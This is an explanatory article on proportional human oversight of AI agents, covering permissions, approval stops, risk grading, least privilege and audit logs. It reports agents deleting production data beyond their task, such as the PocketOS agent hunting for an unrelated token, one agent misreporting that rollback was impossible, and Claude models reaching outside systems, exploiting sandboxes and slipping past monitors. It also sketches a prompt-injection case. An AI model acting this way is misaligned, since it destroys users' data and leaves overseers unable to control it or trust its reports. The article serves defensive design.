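# Proportional human oversight of AI agents: when a log is enough and when a person must approve first

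## AI agents, permissions and the forms of human oversight

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling software tools that read or change other systems. Companies use agents to answer questions from their records, write and deploy code, resolve support tickets and make payments. An agent's mistakes affect the systems it works on, so a company has to decide which actions a person must check beforehand and which it can record for someone to read later.

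Suppose a company connects two agents to the same customer database. Both run on the same model, so neither is more prone to error. The first can only run queries. If an analyst asks it how many customers cancelled in March and it writes a faulty query, the analyst gets a wrong number, but anyone who doubts the number can look up the query in the log and run a better one. The second agent does maintenance and has permission to delete whole tables of records. If it deletes the wrong table, and that table holds production data (the live data a running service depends on), customers may lose the service before anybody opens the log.

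Under the principle of proportional oversight, human checks should grow with an agent's power to act. The first agent would work freely under a log, and the second would wait for a person's approval before deleting anything. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, recommends nearly the same arrangement. Low-risk reads go ahead with narrow access and a log, while deletions, payments, external messages, permission changes and deployments need fresh approval from the owner. The two-agent example makes the principle look easier than it is, because it assumes that reading is harmless, that nobody can restore the table, and that the person approving the deletion would notice if it were the wrong one.

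### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text and, according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "never runs anything on its own." A developer gives the model a list of tools, with a name, a description and the expected inputs for each. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request with the tool's name and arguments, such as a query tool and the text of the query. Ordinary software reads the request, runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model then receives the whole conversation again and produces either another request or a final answer. A long task repeats this loop many times. The model requests a deletion in the same way as a query, and only the text of the request differs.

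Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call the software around the model the harness. It supplies the tools, keeps the credentials, applies the permission rules and decides when the loop ends. They insist on distinguishing the model from the harness because a weak model may run with very broad credentials while a strong one has no authority to act.

A credential is the key, password or token that a system such as a database uses to identify whoever is calling it. The harness attaches one to each request, and the database checks whether that credential permits the operation. The database usually receives no information about who set the task or what they wanted. Surapani and colleagues found that on Amazon's Bedrock Agents platform, the provider can trace every call to the agent's own service role, but the credential does not identify the person the agent is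 acting for.

The statement that an agent "may only run queries" can mean either that the developer has instructed the model never to delete data or that the database blocks deletions from that agent's credential. Only the second limits the agent's action authority, meaning the actions it can carry out given its tools, credentials and permissions. An agent that is instructed only to read data but runs under an administrator's credential has an administrator's authority. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, advises companies to block a tool through access controls rather than rely on a prompt that forbids its use. It also recommends least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires.

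### Where the log and the approval stop sit

Most human oversight of agents happens between the model's request and its execution, or depends on what the harness does in that interval. The harness can log the request and run it at once, or hold it until a person answers. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes such a review step as a pause in which the software shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes according to the answer. This is pre-action approval, in which a proposed action cannot run until a person allows it. In post-action review, a person examines logged actions after they have run. The harness can log the request, the decision and the result, but an approval stop is useful only before the action runs. Zhu and Cai observe that an agent that asks after doing something irreversible is only notifying the person, who can no longer control the action.

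The specification for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that applications log tool use for audit, ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, and show the user the inputs before making a call. It also recommends that a human always be able to deny a call. An application can omit these safeguards and still use the protocol.

A check can sit in the harness or at the service the agent calls, and its position determines what it can catch. Surapani and colleagues consider a calendar assistant whose user wants a summary of the week's meetings. One invitation contains planted text asking for the user's salary details to be sent to an outside address. A check at the mail service finds a valid credential and an external recipient, just as it would if the user had wanted the message sent, so it must either block all external mail or let this message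 through. A check in the harness can do better if the harness has tracked which text came from the user and which from the invitation, but it misses any call that reaches the mail service by another route. In general, a check near the model has more of the context but is easier to get around than one near the resource.

The same trade-off applies to the maintenance agent. The database can refuse a deletion from any credential that lacks the permission, but it cannot check whether the agent picked the table the engineer meant. A person comparing the request with the original task might be able to. It therefore makes sense to put the approval stop in the harness and keep the database's permissions as a backstop. With some tools, developers cannot add their own approval stop. Anthropic runs certain tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the operation has usually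 finished by the time the developer's software receives the response. The developer can log these calls, but has to decide whether to allow them when enabling the tool.

### Authority and autonomy

An approval stop does not change the maintenance agent's permissions. The agent can still delete tables, but it has less autonomy, which is the extent to which an agent decides for itself which steps to take. People often use "powerful" and "autonomous" as if they meant the same thing. Feng and colleagues separate the two ideas in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They describe an agent that can call only a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision, so it has a great deal of autonomy despite its very limited permissions.

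Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, give more realistic cases from public administration. They call authority "agency", while IMDA calls it "action-space". Their Supertool updates official records or sends out formal notices, sometimes irreversibly, but a human operator triggers each step, so it has much authority and little autonomy. Their Autonomous Monitor scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. It is highly autonomous but has little authority, because it cannot alter any system of record. IMDA's software engineering examples illustrate the other two combinations. An agent that can list the files in a directory but needs approval to open one has little authority or autonomy. One that browses the web and writes, tests and deploys code by itself has a lot of both.

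A company worried about its maintenance agent can therefore either take away the agent's permission to delete or keep the permission and require a person's approval. Taking away the permission is safer, but the agent can then no longer do its job. Requiring approval keeps the agent useful, but it takes somebody's time and only works if that person pays attention. Safin and Balta argue that the more an agent does without human involvement, the fewer chances people have to correct it, so its authority has to shrink to what the model can handle reliably alone. They sketch this as a set of curves and don't claim to have measured the relationship. The reasoning seems right, and it explains why they consider an agent with broad authority and little human involvement the hardest to deploy.

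### Four modes of human involvement

Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by which of five roles the user plays: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. IMDA adapts these into four modes, dropping the consultant, who gives an agent feedback and direction without taking over its work. The four modes apply to the maintenance agent as follows.

| Mode | The person's part | When the agent proposes to delete a table |
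|---|---|---|
| The person operates | Reviews and approves every action | The person has already approved each query that led here, and now rules on the deletion |
| The person collaborates | Works alongside the agent, approves significant steps such as any write to a database, and can take over at any time | The person approves, refuses, or does the job by hand |
| The person approves | Steps in only at critical steps or failures | The deletion is one of the few requests that reach anyone |
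| The person observes | Approves nothing, and may audit the actions later | The deletion runs, and the person finds it in the log |

The last of the four modes has the least settled definition. Safin and Balta describe an observer who monitors the agent and can intervene. Feng and colleagues give the observer activity logs and an emergency off-switch, but no other way to change what the agent does. IMDA mentions only that someone may audit the actions afterwards. These differences hardly matter for an agent that drafts a report over several hours. A deletion can finish in seconds, in which case an off-switch is little more useful than an audit.

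Much of the literature uses two older terms, "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". With a human in the loop, the action waits for a person's approval, which covers the first three modes at whatever steps require it. With a human on the loop, the action proceeds unless a person who is watching stops it. If nobody responds, a deletion is therefore blocked under the first arrangement but goes ahead under the second. Reading the log the next morning strictly fits neither term, because it is too late to stop the action, although writers often count log review as on-the-loop oversight.

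Both terms come from outside the study of language models. The engineer Thomas Sheridan wrote of "supervisory control", in which a computer runs a process by itself while human operators occasionally reprogram it and continuously receive information from it. A ten-level scale of automation from the same tradition includes a level at which the human has a limited time to veto an action before the computer carries it out. An article in VentureBeat applies this scale to AI agents. Weapons policy made the vocabulary familiar. In a 2012 report for Human Rights Watch, Bonnie Docherty divided weapons into those that need a human to start the action (in the loop), those whose action a human can abort (on the loop), and those that act without any human involvement (out of the loop).

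The term "human in the loop" can also suggest more oversight than there is. Zhu and Cai point out that someone who approves a plan cannot catch a wrong argument in a later call, and that someone who sees every call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. In the database example, a person may approve "remove obsolete tables" and never learn which tables the agent considered obsolete. The term is informative only when accompanied by a description of what the person sees, when they see it, and what they can refuse.

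### Overseeing the agent or overseeing the action

So far each of the two agents has had one form of oversight, and some organisations do grade each agent as a whole. The pharmaceutical company MSD, in a case study that IMDA published, sorts its agents into five levels. The lowest get a light review, the middle ones get an impact assessment, and the highest are escalated to the company's technical architects. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework from another large enterprise, likewise assigns each agent an allowed level of autonomy, based partly on an assessment of its capability. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run. The certificate would lapse when the agent changed, and they give the example of a new tool that can manipulate a database.

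Grading the whole agent is convenient for deciding whether to deploy it, but too coarse for supervising its work. The maintenance agent probably runs dozens of harmless queries before it proposes one deletion. A single rule for the agent would either require approval for every query or let the deletion through without approval.

The alternative is to grade each action. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, also among IMDA's case studies, reads files without approval. By default it needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts for one session. It also needs approval to run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), but that approval can be permanent for a project or a command. Because a user may observe one action and approve the next within a minute, the modes of involvement describe actions better than they describe agents.

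Surapani and colleagues argue that permission should apply to each tool call because computer security has long tied permission to particular operations. They note that someone who approves an agent's access in advance does so before anyone knows which calls will follow. Users seem to think similarly. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, software practitioners based their permission decisions on scope, risk, the task and the environment. They also cared whether an action matched their intent and whether they could undo it.

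Published designs suggest that most current practice grades actions, though they don't show how many companies do this. The Model Context Protocol lets a tool's developer label it as read-only or destructive, but MCP Blog (2026) reports slow adoption. The specification also warns applications not to trust labels from servers they do not already trust. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks deployers to match human intervention to the risk, reversibility and complexity of each action.

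Action-level oversight can miss harm that comes from a combination of actions. An agent might read a confidential file and then send an email. Each step may be permissible alone, and a reviewer who sees only the email may not know where its contents came from. Surapani and colleagues found no existing mechanism that handles such accumulation more than partially. Another problem is that some tools can do almost anything. A shell command may list a directory or erase it, and the tool's label doesn't show which, so the check has to examine the arguments. CodeBuddy can ask for approval again when a command that the user allowed for fetching documentation reappears with a second command attached.

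Permissions on the whole agent can be combined with rules on single actions. The permissions limit what the agent can do, and the rules determine which of the permitted actions need a person's approval first. MSD is building software that enforces policy on its agents while they run, and intends to have it in place before enabling the higher levels of autonomy.

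## What makes an action risky: authority, severity and reversibility

An organisation that grades single actions needs criteria for doing so. IMDA uses the standard risk-management definition, in which risk combines the likelihood that something goes wrong with the impact if it does, and lists factors for each. It wrote the lists for whole use cases, such as an agent that makes payments, but most of the factors also apply to single actions.

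### Impact and likelihood

Severity is how much harm an action does if it is wrong. It depends more on the setting than on the operation, since the same command can delete a table of old test results or a table of this week's bookings. IMDA suggests asking how much error the business can tolerate in that setting and how many important processes rely on the agent. Scope, which engineers often call the blast radius, is how much the action affects, such as one record or all of them, or one system or several.

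Data sensitivity matters because a mistake with personal or confidential data can do harm even if the agent doesn't change any data, and a disclosure can't be withdrawn. Effects on outsiders matter because an organisation usually can't repair damage in systems it doesn't run. An agent that sends data to another company's service may leak the data or disrupt the service by making too many requests.

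Reversibility is how fully, quickly and cheaply someone can undo an action's effects. One of these does not guarantee the others. A company may recover every record, but only after three days in which its customers could not work. IMDA points out that a change becomes hard to reverse when it creates obligations, as a contract or a sale does. For example, if someone deletes the database row that records a sale, the buyer still expects the goods.

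Likelihood depends more on the agent and its task. An agent that follows a fixed procedure has fewer chances to go wrong than one that picks its own steps, and in a complex task an early mistake can spread to later steps. In IMDA's example, an agent invents an inventory figure, and later steps order far too much or too little. Untrusted content also raises the likelihood, because a language model receives its instructions and its data as the same kind of text. Someone who controls a web page or an email that the agent reads can plant instructions there, as in the earlier calendar invitation example. This is called prompt injection, and an agent that reads only documents maintained by its own company is much less exposed to it. IMDA says the likelihood also rises with the complexity of the whole system, particularly where several agents pass work to one another, and with the use of a vendor's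 agents, whose workings the company may be unable to inspect.

Access to outside systems appears on both of IMDA's lists. An agent that reads the web is easier to manipulate, and one that can also send data out does more damage if someone manipulates it.

Impact is generally easier to estimate than likelihood. An engineer can check what a table contains and whether a backup exists before any agent runs, but measuring an error rate takes many runs, and the rate may change with the next model. Dayos, a Singapore automation company in one of IMDA's case studies, scored every type of IT request its agent might receive on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores don't account for how often the agent errs. That is defensible for an agent with no track record, but it means a routine deletion the company has tested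 many times gets the same score as one the agent has just improvised.

Even questions about impact take some thought to answer. Dayos classes access requests as fully reversible and puts them in its lowest tier. It can revoke access that the agent should not have granted, but it cannot take back what the person read in the meantime.

### Five database actions

The factors give roughly the grades below when applied to the maintenance agent from the previous section. These grades assume live business data and one recent backup.

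| Action | Immediate effect | How someone would undo it | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a query | Changes no records | Nothing to undo, unless the results reach the wrong person | Low, higher for sensitive data |
| Insert one row | Adds one record | Delete the row | Low, unless the row triggers a payment or an order |
| Update every row | Overwrites a value in every record | Recover the old values from the backup or from a log of changes | High |
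| Drop a table | Removes all its records and its structure | Restore it from the backup, losing any later changes that the database did not log elsewhere | High |
| Delete the backup | Changes nothing the service uses | Find another copy, if one exists | High, and highest for the last copy |

An update to every row is often an accident. A command that marks one customer as inactive needs a condition naming that customer, and if the agent leaves it out, the database marks every customer as inactive. This is worse than dropping the table in one respect, because it can take longer to notice. A dropped table usually makes the service fail at once, so somebody investigates, but after a bad update the service may run on false data for days while customers make genuine changes. Restoring a backup would then erase those changes, so the mistake gets harder to undo the longer it goes unnoticed.

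The deleted backup is the easiest of the five to grade wrongly, because the service keeps running as before. Suppose that permanently losing a table would cost a company $1 million, restoring it from a backup would cost $20,000, and the agent drops the wrong table once in 1,000 runs. The expected loss is $20 per run with the backup and $1,000 without it, so deleting the backup makes the agent fifty times as risky even though its error rate hasn't changed. Expected loss also understates the danger to a company that could not survive losing $1 million.

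The grades also depend on the task. If an engineer names the table to drop, the main risk is that the engineer chose badly. If the engineer asks for a tidier database and the agent decides which tables are obsolete, a mistake is more likely, though its impact is the same.

### Where the line between reading and writing fails

The simplest rule for grading risk is to let agents read freely and check them when they write. IMDA reasons that an agent with read-only access to a database cannot affect it. But reading can still do harm through disclosure, and the rule treats all writes alike even though their risks differ greatly.

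Sending an email changes little in the sender's own system, but it gives the recipient a copy that the sender does not control. A later correction may limit the damage, but the recipient has still read the first message. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can reschedule them after an error, with one that writes to people outside the organisation. It lists sending communications as an irreversible action, along with making payments and permanently deleting data.

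Editing source code is usually safer, even though it can change far more. Programmers keep code under version control, most often with Git, a program that stores earlier versions of files. If an agent rewrites a thousand lines badly, the programmer can return to the last saved version with one command. But Git cannot restore work that nobody saved to it. It also normally keeps its local history in a folder inside the project, so a command that wipes the project can wipe the history too. The programmer can then undo the damage only if there is a copy somewhere else.

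Commands that clean up temporary files are harder to grade, because they are routine but a small mistake can make them destructive. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes one that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran before a user lost most of the files on a Mac. The command listed three project folders to delete, followed by the symbol for the user's entire home directory. A reviewer who checked the first three items and approved the rest by habit would have missed it.

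Sometimes a command shows no visible sign of its risk. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked for a script that would give each agent its own temporary folder and clear the folder afterwards. The model started a second copy of itself to check the script for faults. The harness classified the work as risky and switched to an older model, which then tested the deletion command. The test deleted 700 gigabytes, including a week of Guillemot's work, apparently because of a collision between variables. A request to run a safety test sounds harmless, and an approver would have had to read the script and trace its variables to see what it might delete.

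Checking a command's arguments, as the previous section recommended, is therefore not always enough. When an agent runs a script it has just written, the check needs to cover the script's contents. When the script's effect depends on a variable or on the layout of the disk, the safest course is to limit which files the script can reach.

### Intended and actual authority: the PocketOS deletion

An agent's intended authority is what its owner meant it to be able to do. Its actual authority is everything it can do with the tools, files and credentials it can reach, including those nobody meant to give it. On 24 April 2026, the difference between the two allowed a coding agent to delete the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. PocketOS and its hosting company have both published accounts that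 describe the steps in some detail.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the hosting company was Railway. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this sequence:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which is a test copy of the service.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch. It did not report the problem but set out to fix it by deleting a volume, the unit of storage in which Railway keeps an application's data.
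3. It searched for a credential that would allow the deletion and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs give Railway instructions. Railway's software accepted the token and ran the deletion without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the production database. The database disappeared, and so, it seemed, did its backups. Crane puts the time at nine seconds.

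Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, and that nobody had told it to delete a database. The agent's reason for choosing that volume is less certain. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, an IBM article that draws on an interview with Crane, reports that the volume had the same name in staging and production. Crane also quotes an explanation he requested from the model afterwards, which attributes the deletion to a guess that the request would affect only staging. Futurism cautions that his account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. The caution is fair, because a model's later explanation is newly generated text and may not describe what led to the earlier request. The evidence about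 the token and the request doesn't depend on that explanation.

PocketOS never knowingly gave the agent permission to delete production data. But the agent could run commands that reached the internet and read files on the machine, one of which contained a powerful token. Together these gave it the authority to delete the database. A reviewer would have found nothing about volumes in a list of the agent's tools, and would have classed it as a staging agent based on its assignment. To learn its actual authority, the reviewer would have had to find every credential it could read and check what each one allowed.

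Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about how far PocketOS could have limited its token. Crane wrote that nobody could restrict a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", or as powerful as an administrator's account. Abdelwahab replied that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or project, and that users could narrow a project token to one environment. PocketOS's token had account-wide access, the broadest kind. He conceded that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required.

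Crane seems to have been wrong about projects and environments, but he may have been right about operations. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes are limited in where they work. A token that manages the production service's domains has to work in production, so it could presumably have deleted the production volume too. Abdelwahab does mention finer permissions, but for OAuth, which lets outside applications act on a user's behalf.

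Their accounts of the backups also differ. According to Crane, Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume and warned in its documentation that wiping the volume would delete them. The most recent copy he could use was three months old. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion spread to the backups and made them "look unavailable" in Railway's interface, but that Railway also keeps off-site copies of every customer's data in case of disaster. He does not specify which copy Railway used for the recovery. Although Railway had more copies than Crane knew of, he had no recent backup he could restore himself, so his complaint that a backup should not disappear with the original seems justified.

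Railway later restored the data. When Crane published his account, about 30 hours after the deletion, the company still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes his 27 April confirmation that Railway had recovered the data, and describes the restoration as apparently complete. Abdelwahab also writes that the customer has all its data back.

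In the meantime, PocketOS had gone back to its three-month-old copy. On the Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of them, and Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. All the data was later recovered, but too late for that morning's customers. A scheme that grades deletions only by whether the data is eventually recovered would miss most of the harm in this case.

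The deletion was also harder to reverse because the agent used Railway's API. The web dashboard gave users 48 hours to cancel a volume deletion, a delay that Railway has since extended to the API. Deleting a volume was therefore riskier through the API than through the dashboard.

### Other losses of data

Most other cases rest on one person's report, and there is no count of how many agents do similar work without trouble. The cases show which factors were involved in the losses, but they can't establish how common such losses are.

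In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent on the Replit platform had deleted his production database during a code freeze, after he had told it to make no changes. The agent also told him that he could not roll the database back, but he then found that he could. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion, and the company began separating development databases from production ones. Lemkin had intended the agent to have no authority to make changes, but he had expressed this only in the conversation, and the agent still had a working connection to the live data.

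A year later an agent mistook a production database for a test one. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, describes a developer who had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands by itself. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing database structure, to compare two versions of a structure. For this, Prisma uses a "shadow" database, a disposable one that it wipes and rebuilds. The agent gave Prisma the address of the production database as the shadow database's address.

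Prisma reset all 22 tables. Two were not recreated, because Prisma rebuilt the database from outdated instructions that did not include them. The developer could recover most of the content from backups and other sources. This account relies on the developer's own Reddit post. The deciding factor was the agent's actual authority, because its credential allowed it to wipe the live database when the task needed only a comparison. With a read-only credential, the wipe would have failed. Approval might not have helped much, because the command's name suggests a comparison, and a reviewer would have had to recognise one address as the live database to see the danger.

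The largest loss by number of files, again according to one developer, came in September 2026. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the developer had told Claude Code to make its corrections on copies and leave the originals alone. The first ten tasks went well. The eleventh was to rebuild the "mirror", a test copy of the project. Antipov (2026) explains in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that the existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to clear out the old copy. That copy contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the live project.

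It deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, 7,332 from the old mirror and 48,218 from the live project. The deletion also damaged the Git history. InternetUA reports that Git could still list thousands of file names but had lost their contents, and that the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the developer's Reddit post has since disappeared, and Antipov adds that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

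If the account is accurate, the deciding factors were the action's scope, which the links hid, and its reversibility, which depended on a history stored next to the files. The ten earlier successes were weak evidence that the eleventh task would be safe. An agent that fails one task in four will still complete ten in a row about 6% of the time if the tasks are alike and independent. These tasks weren't alike, because the eleventh required a bulk deletion.

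The television case of October 2026 probably does not belong on the list. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* repeated the claim but noted that the broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor", and Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the AI's role as disputed. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4's own investigation found human error and no AI involvement. TV4 has an interest in the outcome, but it is the only party known to have investigated.

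The size of the loss depended on whether the deletion could be undone, no matter who deleted the edit. A backup had failed, so the editors had to re-edit the season, and the premiere slipped into 2027. The whole season would have been lost if the raw footage had not survived.

### Least privilege and withheld permissions

Narrower permissions would have prevented the loss in the Prisma case, and probably at PocketOS, without anyone having to watch the agent. Least privilege is appealing because it reduces the number of permissions an agent can misuse, instead of relying on oversight to catch the misuse.

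The principle applies to time as well as to tools. IMDA recommends that an agent's authority expire after a set period or at the end of a session, that the agent be unable to pass it on, and that it never exceed the authority of the person who delegates it. An engineer with full access to production could follow the last rule and still give all of that access to an agent that needs only a small part of it. IMDA therefore also advises companies that use OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to set up several agents with narrow roles instead of one with unrestricted access. MSD similarly limits agents built into its vendors' software to the vendor's own system by default, because vendors may not have thoroughly tested actions that cross between platforms.

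A company can also withhold a permission altogether. Dayos bars its agent from handling about a tenth of its IT requests, including production deployments and security changes, but says it may reconsider some of them as safeguards improve. At Bank of Singapore, another of IMDA's examples, agents read customers' financial documents and draft a memo on where the customers' wealth came from, but they have no authority to make the decision.

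The maintenance agent could work the same way. It might have permission to measure how often each table is used and to list the unused ones, while an engineer drops the tables with a separate credential. As with an approval stop, a person decides, but here the database enforces the restriction, so the agent cannot bypass it by sending a request outside the harness.

Limiting an agent's permissions means that people have to do the withheld work themselves, and that somebody has to decide in advance what the agent will need. IMDA acknowledges that current authorisation systems mostly use fixed permissions, while an agent on a complex task may need permissions that change as the task develops. Engineers who cannot predict what an agent will need tend to grant too much, and at PocketOS the broad token was also the easy one to create. Least privilege works best for agents with repetitive jobs.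 An agent that investigates and repairs unexpected faults will need some dangerous permissions, and a company still has to choose whether to log their use or require approval first.

### Limits in the system and instructions in the prompt

PocketOS had given its agent safety rules, and Lemkin had told his agent to change nothing, but neither instruction worked. Crane concluded that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing". A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request.

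An instruction is part of the text a model generates its output from. It makes some outputs less likely, but other text in the conversation can outweigh it, such as an error message that seems to call for a fix or text that an attacker has planted. IMDA warns that agents may bypass or "forget" such guardrails. A permission check runs in separate software after the model makes a request, and its result doesn't depend on how the model arrived at that request.

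Whoever writes an instruction also has to anticipate the action. The rule that the PocketOS agent cited afterwards prohibited destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume is not a Git command, so the rule covered it only by analogy. A token without permission to delete volumes would have blocked the deletion however the rule was worded. In the September case, the agent may not have disobeyed. It was told to leave the originals alone, and it wrote a script meant to clear only the copy. No wording would have helped with links that the agent failed to recognise, but a block on changing anything outside the copy would have stopped the script.

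A sandbox provides such a block by letting an agent run commands in a restricted area without being able to change files elsewhere. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. The model would try to redefine the variable that holds the home directory's location so that it pointed to a temporary folder, then delete the real home directory by mistake. OpenAI found that this happened most often when users had enabled full access and were running its coding agent, Codex, without sandboxing or automatic review. A rate can't be calculated from a handful of reports, and people who turn off the sandbox may also give the agent riskier work. Still, the finding makes sense, because a working sandbox would block the deletion even if the model made the same mistake. But sandboxes are not available everywhere. Antipov notes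 that Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not run on Windows without an added Linux layer, and the September deletion took place on Windows.

System limits can also fail, because they enforce whatever somebody configured. Railway's software checked the PocketOS token, and the token passed. Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's newer server for AI tools, where the user picks the projects an agent can reach and the tokens are short-lived and not stored on disk. He writes that because the server offers only a fixed set of tools, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue." That claim is too strong, because an agent that can also run shell commands and finds an old token in a file can bypass the new server, just as the PocketOS agent bypassed the dashboard.

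Instructions remain useful for behavior that permissions cannot specify, such as asking the user when a credential fails instead of looking for another one. They can make the model less likely to make a bad request, and system limits reduce the damage if it makes one anyway. IMDA advises companies to test their restrictions before deployment by attempting actions the agent should not be able to perform. At PocketOS, a useful test would have had to try every token on the machine, including the one for web domains.

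## Review after the action: what a log can and cannot do

Permissions limit the damage an agent can do, but within those limits the agent takes most actions with nobody watching. If one goes wrong, investigators have to work from the log. Their success depends on what someone chose to record beforehand and whether anyone reads it in time.

### What a useful log contains

Suppose an analyst doubts the number of March cancellations that the query agent reported. An entry reading "queried the customer table" would not help, because the mistake may be one wrong date in the query. For each tool call, the log needs roughly these fields:

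| Field | Entry for the cancellations query | Use in a review |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | The query agent, with its model and version | Separates its calls from those of other software |
| Delegating person | The analyst who asked | Allows a comparison with what that person wanted and was entitled to see |
| Tool | Database query | Identifies the kind of action |
| Exact parameters | The full text of the query | Allows someone to find the mistake or repeat the call |
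| Result | The rows returned, or the error message | Establishes whether the action took effect, and on how much |
| Time | Start and finish | Places the action before or after other events |

The identity of the person who delegated the task is the easiest field to lose. The database usually can't determine it from the agent's credential, so the harness has to record it. The log should also include refused calls. If an agent tries to open a payroll table three times and gets an error each time, it has done no damage, but somebody should find out why it was looking there.

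A harness may also save a model's written reasoning about its next step. This can help a reviewer find where a task went wrong, but it is weaker evidence than the calls and their results. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security tests, and said that Claude had apparently mistaken the targets for part of a simulation. Anthropic revised this explanation in a fuller assessment that September. The models had regularly written that the internet was simulated, but they had considerable evidence that it was real. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

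A log that stores every result in full becomes a second copy of the customer database, and the company has to protect it as carefully as the original. If the log stores only the identifiers of the rows the agent read, the company can usually still work out whose data it was. In the European Union, what to record is also partly a legal matter. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists draft standards for logging under the AI Act.

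### Protecting the log from the agent

An agent that can edit its own log can destroy the evidence of a mistake, even without trying to hide it. In the September 2026 case, a log kept inside the project could have been lost along with the Git history.

The harness or the service the agent calls should write the log and immediately send each entry to storage that the agent's credentials cannot change. Append-only storage accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to edit or delete old ones. To detect tampering by someone with more access, engineers can also chain the entries by including in each one a short fingerprint computed from the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, it will no longer match the fingerprint in the next one. Someone who controlled the whole log could recompute the chain, so the company also needs to keep a recent fingerprint somewhere else.

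These protections don't help with actions the log doesn't record. If an agent finds a stray token and calls a service directly, as at PocketOS, the harness may record only a shell command. An engineer can find such calls by comparing the harness's log with the service's own and looking for operations that match none of the agent's intended tools.

### Turning the record into review

If nobody reads the log, it becomes useful only after someone has noticed the harm by other means. The fastest remedy is an alert, a rule that checks every new entry and messages a person when it finds a match, for instance when a query returns more than 10,000 customers or an agent connects to an address outside the company. But an alert covers only what somebody anticipated, and people soon ignore one that goes off too often.

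Reading a random sample of entries gives a fair estimate of how often the agent errs, and nobody has to predict the mistakes in advance. But it often misses rare events. If a reviewer reads 5% of the entries, a single harmful action has a 95% chance of going unread. Repeated mistakes are easier to catch, because the chance that the sample includes at least one passes 50% after 14 occurrences and 90% after 45. A company can improve these odds by having someone read every large export and every refused call, and sampling only the rest.

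In a scheduled audit, the auditor reviews a whole period. They can search for sequences, such as a confidential file read shortly before an outgoing email, and list permissions the agent never used so that somebody can remove them. Audits sometimes find a weakness before it causes harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations and found various misconfigured sandboxes. Models had used the faults but had not compromised any outside system.

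Logs are harder to review when there are many of them. Fortune (2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 logged test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, Anthropic discovered that it had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. One of them contained a fourth incident, which had been logged about seven months earlier, in January.

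Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each would have needed about 77 working years. The search found nothing else as serious, although a model reviewer can also be wrong. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact. They missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

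### Whether a read-only agent needs only a log

The argument for giving a read-only agent nothing more than a log has three premises:

1. Reading changes nothing, so there is nothing to undo.
2. If the agent gives a wrong answer, people can correct it once they find the error.
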